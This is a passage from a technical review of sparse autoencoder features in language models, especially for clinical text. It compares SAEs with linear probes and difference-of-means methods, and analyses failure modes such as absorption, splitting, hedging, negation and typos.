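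Like an SAE, a difference-of-means direction is specific to one layer. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, calculated these directions for 17 concepts at every layer of 29 models. Between the first and last layers of the range where a concept was forming, the directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.285, so a direction from one layer may be useless at another.

### Scarce labels, noisy labels and changed text

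If each feature stands for one concept, a classifier that uses a few features should need fewer training examples than one that has to learn a direction from thousands of activation values. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, six of which sort medical texts by type of cancer or class of disease.

The researchers ran each text through Gemma-2-9B and encoded the last token's activation with Gemma Scope SAEs. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on those features. They compared this classifier with a logistic regression on the raw activations and four other standard classifiers.

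With so many SAE probes to choose from, some would beat other methods by luck. The researchers therefore simulated a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. SAE probes are useful only if including them improves results on new test data.

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
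| Ample, balanced data | Nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | Chosen in 14 of 113 tasks; slightly worse on average |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Noisy labels | Up to half of the labels flipped | No average gain |
| Changed text | Eight tasks with altered test texts, such as translations | Often worse than logistic regression |

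In the last two conditions, validation data are a poor guide to the test data, so the researchers compared an SAE probe with logistic regression directly. Results on Llama 3.1 8B were similar in the first four conditions. Newer SAE designs did slightly better than older ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A feature can miss a concept when the wording changes. A feature for the phrase "living room" identified it almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the texts into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature didn't fire on the French phrase at all. But the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model, did respond in many languages. Still, a kidney failure feature that looks perfect on one hospital's notes could depend on that hospital's wording.

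The study is weaker evidence about medicine than about text in general. Its main results are averages in which the six medical tasks have little weight, and its SAEs were trained on general text. An SAE trained on clinical notes might do better. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even a model's true features might give a classifier only a mild advantage.

### Why another study found an advantage

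Gallifant and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with the same family of models and SAEs. They summed each feature's activation over all the tokens in a text, set totals above 1 to 1 and the rest to 0, and trained a logistic regression on the result. None of the tasks was medical. The main ones were detecting toxic messages, harmful requests, and prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

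The SAE classifiers often beat both a word-count classifier and a probe on raw activations. On toxic messages in several languages, their F1 scores were 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for the probe. However, the SAE classifiers used every token, while the probe used only the last one.

Kantamneni and colleagues measured how much this matters. In their tests, SAE probes on the last token beat the alternatives on 2.2% of datasets. When they let the SAE probes use all the tokens, the win rate rose to 19.6%, which looks like a real advantage. They then gave the raw activations a similar opportunity, with a probe that learns which tokens to focus on:

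$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\, (h_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{\exp(h_t \cdot q)}{\sum_s \exp(h_s \cdot q)}$$

Here $q$ determines how much weight each token gets and $v$ is the direction that detects the concept. With this probe among the alternatives, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. Lamsiyah and colleagues agree that the choice of baseline matters, but note that it may not explain the whole disagreement, since the two studies also used different data and selected features differently.

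Gallifant and colleagues also tested whether the features transfer. When tested on other languages, classifiers trained on English messages had F1 scores 15 to 20% lower than classifiers trained on those languages. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers applied SAEs trained on text to a model that processes images and used the features to classify photographs of everyday objects, Indian food and flowers. They called the results promising but said a fuller study was needed. Both results are weak evidence about whether a diagnosis feature would transfer from English notes to French ones, or from notes to X-rays.

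### DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which built Gemma Scope, reported that linear probes on raw activations detected harmful intent in users' requests better than SAE probes did, especially for kinds of request that were missing from the training data. Training SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes also generalised worse when the team trained them on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

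The team then gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority but kept them as one tool among several. Later that year, it described a "pragmatic" approach to interpretability, in which researchers start from a concrete problem and try simple methods first. Google has since released Gemma Scope 2, so work on SAEs did not stop completely. The team's findings are not fully independent of the study of 113 datasets, because Neel Nanda, who leads the team, was a senior author of both.

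### Detection and steering on the same concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025; not either of the Wu groups cited in earlier sections) compared the methods on both detection and steering. They took 500 concepts for each of four model layers from the automatically generated names of Gemma Scope features. For each concept, they had a language model write training texts that contained it, and collected ordinary replies as negative examples. The supervised methods used 144 training examples per concept. The test set also included near misses, in which a related word had a different meaning.

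For steering, another language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a low rating on any one of them sharply lowers the score. The table gives averages over the two Gemma 2 models.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
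| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | | 0.615 |
| One direction trained for both jobs (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | |
| SAE feature, chosen by its name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen using the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The low detection score for SAEs seems to be mostly due to the feature names. Ignoring the names and picking the feature that best separated the labelled examples closed about 90% of the gap with the difference of means. So there usually was a feature that detected the concept well, but choosing by name led to a different one. An auditor who relies on names would have the same problem. An auditor with labelled examples could find the right feature, but could also use the examples to calculate a difference of means, which works slightly better and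 doesn't require an SAE.

The SAEs were trained on the base version of Gemma-2-2B but applied to its instruction-tuned version. This mismatch probably doesn't explain their low scores, because the SAEs did even worse on the 9-billion-parameter model, where there was no mismatch. A more serious problem is that the test was easy. Word counts alone scored 0.914, probably because a model told to write about a concept tends to use the most obvious words for it. In clinical notes, "no evidence of acute kidney failure" contains the same obvious words as a positive diagnosis, so word counts might do much worse there.

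The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but much worse than an SAE feature for steering, as in the example with (1, −1). SAE features steered worse than the difference of means, and prompting did far better than either. The MedGemma experiment is a small medical parallel, since rewording the questions achieved much of what removing the phrasing feature did.

Results from 2026 are mixed. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found that SAE features can come close to the LoRA result on AxBench if a supervised method selects and names them. This supports the idea that bad names and bad selection had limited SAEs' performance. But LoRA scored well below prompting in the original comparison, and supervised selection loses the SAE's advantage of working without labels. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a benchmark in which researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B to answer in a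 chosen language. A difference of means scored 84.5 when calculated from raw activations and 42.3 when calculated from SAE features. The two versions used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

### Predicting side effects from a drug's name

The clearest medical test of SAE features as predictors is *Probing Large Language Model Hidden States for Adverse Drug Reaction Knowledge* (Berkowitz, Weissenbacher and colleagues, 2025). The team, at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, tested whether Gemma-2-9B's activations for a drug's name show which harmful reactions the drug can cause. Both the model and the SAE were general-purpose, so the study tested medical knowledge from ordinary pretraining.

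They used a public reference set of 399 drug-reaction pairs. There is good evidence that the drug causes the reaction in 165 pairs, and no such evidence in the other 234. For each drug name, they took each feature's highest strength across the name's tokens. They then trained a separate logistic regression for each reaction, with an L1 penalty so that it would use only a few of the 131,072 features.

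With features from layer 9, the AUROC was 0.957 for acute kidney injury, 0.902 for acute liver injury, 0.954 for heart attacks and 0.963 for bleeding in the stomach or intestines. Asking the model directly, with a prompt that allowed only "yes" or "no", did significantly worse for every reaction except liver injury, where there was no detectable difference. The researchers put little effort into the prompt, so a better one might narrow the gap.

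The more important comparison is with a small neural network that Berkowitz and colleagues trained on the raw activations. It did about as well as the SAE features, with no statistically significant difference. They conclude that the SAE loses little information, which is plausible, although about 100 drugs per reaction are too few to rule out a modest difference. The study shows that a simple classifier works on SAE features, but it did not include a linear probe on the raw activations, so it is unclear whether a simple classifier would also work without the SAE.

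The high scores may also partly reflect the way drugs are named. For example, ACE inhibitors, a class of blood pressure drugs, have names ending in "-pril" and share many side effects. If enalapril is in the training data and lisinopril is in the test data, a classifier can get lisinopril right by recognising the ending. Testing a word-count classifier that uses fragments of the names would show how much of the result this explains. So would keeping all the drugs of each class together in either the training or the test data.

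Many of the selected features are also hard to interpret. In a brief manual check, the researchers judged only 46.6% of them to be at least somewhat related to science. The kidney injury classifier used a feature named "references to footwear or ankle attributes", which they suggest may reflect conditions that affect mobility or circulation. The feature could also be misnamed, or its selection could be a coincidence, since a classifier that chooses from 131,072 features using so few drugs will easily find some that fit by chance.

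The frozen-feature classifier in the mortality study didn't match ordinary fine-tuning either.

### Finding concepts that nobody labelled

Defenders of SAEs can reply that these tests don't measure discovery. A probe can find only a concept for which someone has already collected examples, while an SAE produces a list of candidates without anyone specifying what to look for. Lamsiyah and colleagues largely agree. They recommend starting with a supervised probe to predict a known target and with directions in the raw activations to control the output. In their view, the case for an SAE is stronger when researchers want to discover concepts or use one set of features for many questions.

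Kantamneni and colleagues tested the argument on two datasets. The first contained sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature often didn't match the labels, and many of the mismatched labels were wrong. The second dataset mixed human and machine-written texts, and the best feature responded mostly to punctuation. This revealed that the machine-written texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a classifier could tell them apart without using their content.

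Both discoveries are real, but the researchers also reached them with ordinary logistic regression. In the first case, they read the sentences where the classifier's confident predictions differed from the labels. In the second, they ran the classifier over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that its highest scores were on punctuation. However, the SAE's single grammar feature was more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences, and an SAE can separate several patterns that a single classifier would combine.

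The best medical example is MedGemma's feature for formal phrasing, which Sadanandan and Behzadan found by comparing questions that got contradictory answers. Nobody had labelled the questions as formal or casual, so there was nothing to train a probe on. Once someone suspects that formality matters, though, labelling a few hundred questions is easy. A simpler way to look for it would be to average the difference in activations across the 158 contradictory pairs, then read the questions that score highest and lowest along that direction. If formality were obvious from those questions, the SAE would have been convenient but unnecessary.

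Another example is the mistaken link between athlete's foot and ovarian cancer in DILA's table of features and codes. Few people would think to test for that error, and the table made it visible without a separate probe for every pair of concept and diagnosis. The wound-healing feature behind the highlighted "and" is a weaker example, because the notes already had codes for wound infections and researchers could have trained a probe for the concept.

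These examples reveal something about a model, but discovering something new about patients is harder, and the reported results mostly match what doctors already know. The *Glyph* study comes closest, because many of its associations between features and later diagnoses were replicated at other hospitals. But the link it found between signs of cirrhosis and later liver cancer is well known, and an association with an unfamiliar feature would still need a clinical explanation. Berkowitz and colleagues hope that their method will reveal unknown side effects, but they tested it only on a reference set of drugs whose effects experts had already classified. A stronger test would train the classifier on what was known up to a certain year, check whether its predictions match side effects reported later, and compare it with a linear probe on the raw activations given the same task.

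## Where one feature does not mean one clinical concept

The best remaining argument for SAEs is that they can reveal concepts for which nobody has collected labels. To use them this way, an auditor has to treat each feature as one concept, present when the feature fires and absent when it doesn't. That assumption can fail even if the SAE reconstructs well and the feature has a convincing name, because training optimizes for short codes and accurate reconstructions, neither of which requires features to match the concepts doctors use. Researchers have studied most of these failures on general text or spelling, and much less on clinical notes.

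### Splitting: one concept, several features

In *feature splitting*, a concept that has one feature in a narrow SAE dictionary divides into several features in a wider one. In a hypothetical example, a single diabetes feature might divide into features for type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes, diabetic kidney disease and the abbreviation "DM2". The two features for a raised diaphragm in MAIRA-2's dictionary may be a real example.

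In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) measured splitting with features for the first letter of a word. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, words starting with L had two features, one for lowercase and one for uppercase. The researchers trained a small classifier on the best single feature for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split whenever an extra feature raised the F1 score by more than 0.03.

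The same test would work for diabetes. Suppose the best feature fires on 60 of 100 passages about diabetes and on nothing else, and a second feature fires on another 35. Using both features raises the F1 score from 0.75 to 0.97, so the auditor should treat them as a group. Splitting does little harm if the auditor knows about it, and a doctor may prefer separate features for the two types of diabetes. But someone who ablates only the first feature and sees little change could wrongly conclude that the model ignores diabetes.

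A wider dictionary can add new features as well as split old ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight SAEs for GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, by adding features from a wider SAE to a narrower one. An added feature improves the reconstruction if it carries information the narrower SAE lacked, and worsens it if that information was already there and is now included twice.

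Trying every combination would take too long, so as a shortcut, a feature counted as new if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the narrower SAE. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE were new. One fired on "make sure". On text containing that phrase, the smallest SAE's squared error rose by 0.59, twice as much as the larger SAE's. An auditor who wants better coverage of rare diseases therefore needs a wider SAE, but will probably also get more fragments of common diseases.

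### Absorption: a general feature with gaps

In *absorption*, a feature seems to represent a general concept but does not fire on some cases because a more specific feature fires instead. Suppose a feature fires on pneumonia, wound infections and urinary infections, and a doctor names it "infection". If only a separate feature fires on sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, an audit that relies on the "infection" feature will miss some of the sickest patients.

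Chanin and colleagues found a feature in Gemma-2-2B that detected words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81 but did not fire on "short". A feature for the word "short" fired instead. The "short" feature's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, which compensated. Ablating it affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than ablating any other feature. Ablation no longer had a significant effect when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part from its direction, so the model was using the "short" feature to spell the word.

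The sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement. Let $f_1$ be the direction for infection and $f_2$ the direction for whatever sepsis adds to it, both of length 1 and perpendicular. Every token about sepsis has the activation $f_1 + f_2$. In the proof by Chanin and colleagues, a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption. The encoder of the infection feature uses $f_1 - \delta f_2$, and the decoder direction of the sepsis feature is $f_2 + \delta f_1$. On sepsis, the infection feature then has strength $1 - \delta$ and the sepsis feature has strength 1, so the reconstruction is

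$$(1-\delta)\, f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$. If $p_{11}$ is the share of tokens about sepsis and $p_{10}$ the share about other infections, the average sparsity penalty is $p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$. This penalty is lowest at $\delta = 1$, where the infection feature doesn't fire on sepsis tokens.

The proof lets the sepsis direction grow longer than 1, which most SAEs forbid. With all directions held at length 1, the penalty on a sepsis token is $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, so the reward for absorption is smaller but still there:

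| Token | Infection feature | Sepsis feature | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection without sepsis | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sepsis, no absorption | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sepsis, full absorption | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

If 200 of 1,000 infected patients have sepsis and the infection feature misses them, it fires on only 800 of the infected patients, although it never fires on a patient without an infection. The usual tests of a feature's name are unlikely to reveal this. In a detection test, the positive examples are passages on which the feature fired, so the missed sepsis passages could appear only among the negative examples, and a random sample of those would contain few of them.

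Absorption can also be partial. Chanin and colleagues varied the general concept's strength in a toy model. When the general and specific concepts both had strength 1, the general feature fired at 0.22 instead of 1. When the general concept's strength fell to 0.75, the feature did not fire. Absorption also occurred when the specific concept appeared without the general one 5% of the time, with the general feature dropping to 0.67 whenever both were present. Diagnoses that usually occur together could therefore weaken each other's features, even if neither is a subtype of the other.

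Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Removing the L1 penalty doesn't prevent it, because a TopK SAE also limits how many features can be active at once, and absorption uses one active feature instead of two. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, since it counts only cases where the general feature doesn't activate at all and one other feature clearly dominates. *SAEBench* also counts partial absorption and cases where several features together absorb the general one.

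*SAEBench* also measures each feature's contribution directly, without ablation. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes this measure as more consistent across layers. The original ablation-based measure stopped working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because attention had already moved the information about the first letter to another token. This matters for medical coding models, whose SAEs are applied to the last layer.

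*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from first letters to families of concepts, making it more relevant to medicine. A clinical version could start with a linear probe for infection. On each passage where the probe detects infection but the infection feature is inactive, the researcher would look for another feature whose contribution points along the probe's direction. If many of those features concern sepsis, the researcher would need to give the "infection" feature a narrower name or count the sepsis features along with it.

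### Conditions that occur together

Two conditions, such as heart failure and acute kidney injury, can also merge into one feature, which is called *composition*. As in the earlier example with kidney failure and anaemia, if a patient has both conditions at strength 1, separate features add 2 to the L1 penalty, while a combined feature adds only 1.41.

The saving justifies adding a combined feature to the dictionary only if the combination is common enough. Suppose, for example, that 40 tokens concern heart failure alone, 30 concern kidney injury alone and 30 concern both. The two separate features give a total penalty of 130, and adding the combined feature lowers it to about 112. If only one token concerned both conditions, the combined feature would save 0.59 in total, and its place in the dictionary would probably be more useful for something else.

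The combined feature may be clinically valid. Doctors call linked heart and kidney failure cardiorenal syndrome, and the ICD also has combination codes. But the heart failure feature may now fire only on patients with healthy kidneys, so an auditor who searches for heart failure would miss patients with both conditions, just as in absorption.

Leask and colleagues tested whether the 49,152 features of a GPT-2 SAE could be broken into smaller parts. They trained a second SAE, a *meta-SAE*, on the first one's feature directions instead of on activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to describe each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts such as science, famous people, "German" and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with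 20% by guessing.

The parts that the meta-SAE found also resembled the features of smaller SAEs trained on GPT-2's activations. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so the parts don't fully account for a feature like "Einstein". In a medical SAE, a feature for diabetic kidney disease might similarly contain diabetes, kidney disease and something specific to the combination.

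Leask and colleagues call a set of features *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no feature divides into simpler ones. Narrower SAEs are incomplete because they miss features that wider SAEs find, and the meta-SAE results suggest that the features in wide SAEs are often not atomic. Different seeds also give different dictionaries, so the set isn't unique either. Leask and colleagues conclude that no width gives the one correct list and recommend trying several widths for the task at hand. They studied only two fairly small models, though, and their results don't rule out another method finding canonical features.

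### Why a narrower dictionary does not help

Absorption gets worse as a dictionary gets wider, but a dictionary with too few features has the opposite problem. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed that if a dictionary has room for only one of two correlated concepts, its feature mixes in part of the other. They call this *hedging*, and it comes from the reconstruction error rather than the sparsity penalty.

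Suppose 30% of tokens concern heart failure alone, 10% concern heart failure with kidney injury, and the SAE has one feature for all of them. If the feature's direction is exactly heart failure, (1, 0), the SAE reconstructs the first group perfectly but misses the kidney injury in the second, for an average squared error of 0.10. Tilting the direction 17 degrees toward kidney injury, to (0.96, 0.29), makes reconstruction slightly worse for the first group and much better for the second, which lowers the average error to 0.07.

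The tilted feature fires at 0.96 for heart failure alone and at 1.25 for heart failure with kidney injury. An auditor could easily mistake the higher value for a sign of more severe heart failure. The feature would also respond weakly to a patient with kidney injury and a healthy heart. Ablating it would remove some of the evidence for kidney injury, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model uses heart failure for a prediction that depends on kidney injury.

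Negative correlation also causes hedging. Few patients have both type 1 and type 2 diabetes, so a feature for one could include a negative amount of the other. In toy experiments, a higher L1 penalty removed hedging between weakly positively correlated concepts, but not between negatively correlated ones or between a concept and its subtype. An SAE with one feature for each concept learned the right directions whether the concepts were positively or negatively correlated, but a real model probably has more concepts than any dictionary has features.

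Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso measured hedging in real models by adding 64 features to a trained SAE and training it further. They checked whether the original features' directions had moved along those of the new features, compared with a copy of the SAE trained for the same time without additions. In Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, but even the widest, with 65,536, showed some. The SAEs for the coding and mortality models had 6,144 and 8,192 features. Those models are much smaller than Gemma, so its thresholds may not apply to them, but hedging could well affect the clinical features reported for them.

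### "No pneumonia" and "father had pneumonia"

"No pneumonia", "father had pneumonia" and "pneumonia in 2019" all mention pneumonia, but none means that the patient has it now. They differ from a current diagnosis in negation, *experiencer* (the person who has the condition) and time, respectively. A feature that fires on all three could reasonably be labeled "pneumonia", but it would be a poor indicator of whether the patient currently has pneumonia.

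General language models do have features for negation. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) looked for them in three models and found single features whose directions strongly control whether a statement is positive or negative, in four languages. The features responded to different things:

- In Gemma-3-4B, the feature fired on negation words themselves.
- In Llama-3.1-8B, it fired on the tokens that the negation applied to.
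- In Qwen3.5-9B, it fired on both.

In "no pneumonia", a feature like Gemma's would fire on "no", and one like Llama's would fire on "pneumonia". Only the second kind shows that the disease is absent at the word "pneumonia" itself. This difference may come from layer depth as much as from the model, because the Gemma feature came from layer 4, where an activation still contains little information about the surrounding words.

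These findings suggest that a model may represent "no pneumonia" as pneumonia plus negation. If so, an SAE with a feature for each would describe the model correctly, and it would be a mistake to interpret the pneumonia feature by itself. The negation feature in O'Neill and colleagues' medical SAE is consistent with this, but they didn't test whether their disease features fire on negated diseases.

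Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a study relevant to time that located grammatical tense in a model's features and used English features to steer it. Clinical text often expresses time without tense, as in "history of pneumonia", which has no verb. None of the medical SAE studies described so far reports testing negation, experiencer or time.

A *contrast set*, a set of sentences that differ only in the property being tested, could determine what a pneumonia feature represents. The table shows how three kinds of feature would behave on such a set.

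| Sentence | Word detector | Topic feature | Current diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The X-ray shows pneumonia." | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| "The X-ray shows no pneumonia." | Fires | Fires | Silent |
| "Her father had pneumonia." | Fires | Fires | Silent |
| "She had pneumonia in 2019." | Fires | Fires | Silent |
| "Fever, cough and new consolidation in the right lung." | Silent | Fires | Fires |

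The last sentence describes the usual signs of pneumonia without naming it, so it distinguishes a feature for the disease from one for the word "pneumonia". Clinicians would need to write or check the sentences, and include several wordings and many diseases. With 200 sentences of each kind, the firing rates would be accurate to within about 7 percentage points. Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that, in general, controls should preserve whatever is held constant in the claim. Here the disease, the length and the style should stay the same while the patient's status changes.

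The token at which a feature is read also matters. In a model that generates text, attention covers only the current and earlier tokens, so the activation at "pneumonia" in "pneumonia was ruled out" can't reflect the negation, and it isn't an error for a feature to fire there. The test should therefore record activations at the disease word and again at the end of the sentence. It should also record the feature's raw score before the threshold is applied, because a score just below the threshold is a much weaker sign of absence than a strongly negative one. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) studied features that disappear even though the input keeps a consistent meaning. In Gemma models, many of these features were still weakly aligned with the activation at the noun, while in Mistral-7B nearly all had turned negative.

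A linear probe trained on the same sentences would show whether the problem is in the model or the SAE. If the probe separates current pneumonia from the other cases but no SAE feature does, the model has the information and the SAE hasn't isolated it. If the probe also fails, the model may not represent the difference along a single direction at that layer. A small classifier that combines the pneumonia and negation features would test whether they can separate the cases together when neither can alone.

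### Concepts that need more than one direction

SAEs are designed on the assumption that each concept is a direction, but some concepts take up several dimensions. According to Leask and colleagues, Engels and others found a group of GPT-2 features that together arrange the days of the week in a circle. If the seven days lie evenly on a circle of radius 1, a feature pointing at Monday scores 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and below zero for the other four days. It would fire on three days, and no single feature would stand for "day of the week". Months or times of day in a patient's record could have a similar shape, and the stages of kidney disease might lie along a curve, though nobody has shown this for a medical model.

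Li and colleagues also found structure on a larger scale. They recorded which features of a Gemma-2-2b SAE tend to fire in the same 256-token stretches of text and grouped them on that basis alone. Features in the same group also pointed in similar directions far more often than expected by chance. Mathematics and code features formed one such group. The researchers ask whether single features are the most natural units for understanding a model. For a disease with many signs, a group of features may be a better unit than any single feature.

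An SAE can also use two features where the model uses one direction. Most SAEs allow only positive strengths, so if a model represents high and low potassium as opposite ends of one direction, the SAE needs a feature for each end. *AbsTopK* (2025) allows negative strengths, so one feature can represent both. The auditor then has to check the sign as well as the feature's name.

### Typos in hurried notes

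Doctors often write notes quickly, with misspellings and improvised abbreviations. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) found in *At the Edge of Understanding* that typos increase the number of active features. They trained a small GPT-2 model and its SAEs on simple stories without spelling errors, then put a typo in a growing share of the words. When every word had a typo, about 30% more features were active at layer 6. The model processed text one character at a time, so the typos did not change the number of tokens.

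A similar increase appeared in Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. With typos in 5% of the words, Llama's accuracy dropped from 66.7% to 51.0%. The accuracy of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, even though its reasoning often seemed to identify the typos.

Suresh and colleagues call the extra features spurious concepts. Their experiments show that more features are active, but it's less clear that the model has inferred concepts that aren't in the text. The small model's SAE was also trained without typos, so it may represent unfamiliar activations poorly. In Llama, a misspelt word often splits into more tokens, so more features can fire. Some of the extra features may also correctly represent a misspelling. The result is a problem for auditors whichever explanation is right, because a typo in a note could activate a feature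 for an unrelated disease.

The researchers also propose an *energy score* that flags unusual inputs:

$$F(h) = \frac{\|h - \hat h\|^2}{s} + \sum_i f_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $s$ is the median reconstruction error on the training data and $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ fires there. The score is high when the SAE reconstructs badly or when rare features fire. It could warn an auditor not to trust the features on a particular note. But a feature that fires on one token in 10,000 has a weight of 9.2, whether the cause is a typo or a rare disease. A hospital would need to check that the warning doesn't mostly flag its unusual patients.

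### What the remedies achieve

Matryoshka SAEs, from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), are the best-known remedy for absorption. If the infection feature is in the smallest of the nested dictionaries and the sepsis feature is only in a larger one, the smallest dictionary's reconstruction gets worse when the infection feature doesn't fire on septic patients, so the loss discourages this.

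According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), this design does best or nearly best on several *SAEBench* tests, but doesn't ensure that the same useful features return in another training run. *HiPACE* (2026) adds that "reduced absorption" refers to features that skip some of the cases they should cover. This is separate from whether the dictionary contains a direction for the general concept.

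The smallest nested dictionary is a very narrow SAE, which makes hedging worse, so Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso gave each level its own weight in the loss. Hedging adds some of the specific concept to the general feature's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so the two effects can cancel with the right weight. In a toy model with one general concept and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level gave almost perfect features.

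In Gemma-2-2B, the researchers made each level's weight about 0.75 times that of the next larger level. Averaged over ten seeds, this did better than both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs on sparse probing, splitting and one test of targeted removal, and absorption stayed low. Higher weights did better on a second removal test, which should measure much the same thing, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They also found that one set of weights can't always balance every concept.

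There is little medical evidence for Matryoshka SAEs. In Mu and Chen's mortality models, the Matryoshka version had a lower AUROC than the TopK version in three of the four main comparisons. They didn't measure absorption, so we can't infer much from these results about whether the features were cleaner.

*C²R* (2026) adds a penalty that encourages consistent features across different inputs. Its results depend on the penalty's weight:

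| SAE | Absorption | Composition | Features per letter | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.199 | 0.332 | 1.12 | 0.920 |
| "Ort" baseline | 0.061 | 0.105 | 1.12 | 0.920 |
| C²R, weight 5 | 0.059 | 0.099 | 1.08 | 0.924 |
| C²R, weight 10 | 0.043 | 0.078 | 1.04 | 0.917 |

Absorption falls by about 70% at a weight of 5, with no loss of interpretability, but the existing "Ort" baseline achieves nearly the same. Splitting improves only slightly, from 1.12 to 1.08, which means 28 features for the 26 letters instead of 29. The usual composition score, as *Tree SAE* (2026) explains, measures how similar each feature's direction is to its nearest neighbour's. It could miss the problem in a dictionary that had the combined heart and kidney feature but neither separate one, because the combined feature might have no near neighbour.

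*C²R* also reports that features for rarer letters did not show more absorption. This is mildly encouraging for rare diseases, but even the rarest first letter is far more common than most diagnoses.

A different approach is to choose the concepts in advance. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, first trained an ordinary SAE and then used labelled examples to tie each concept in a given ontology to its own feature, or *slot*. The remaining features stayed free to reconstruct everything else. Extra loss terms kept the slots from correlating with the free features and made the slots sufficient to predict the answer.

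The test used GPT-2, fine-tuned on biographies of 1,000 invented people. The six concepts were types of fact, such as a person's birth date or university. Switching off the slot for one fact and switching on another made the model answer the other question 94.8% of the time. On a harder task with 20 relations and two steps of reasoning, such swaps succeeded four times as often as with an ordinary SAE. The paper also reports that its features separate concepts between 9 and infinitely many times better than the ordinary SAE's, but the upper figure is infinite only because the ordinary SAE scored exactly zero on this measure.

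Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the training produces the match between slots and concepts, and that the model may not naturally organise the concepts this way. Like a linear probe, a slot for kidney failure would therefore show that the model contains usable information about kidney failure, but not that it has a single unit for it.

Medicine would also need a different loss. AlignSAE ties concepts to slots with

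$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \text{CE}\big(\text{softmax}(z_{\text{concept}}),\, y\big)$$

where $z_{\text{concept}}$ holds the strengths of the slots and $y$ is the one correct concept. The softmax makes the slots compete. Suppose that a passage has the label "sepsis" and that the slots for infection and sepsis both have strength 2. With only these two slots, the loss is 0.69. Silencing the infection slot lowers it to 0.13. Applied directly to the ICD hierarchy, this loss would train a general feature to go silent whenever a specific one fires, which is the very fault that an ontology should prevent. Giving each code a separate yes-or-no loss would avoid the competition and allow several diagnoses at once. It would still need labels for individual passages, which MIMIC's codes don't provide.
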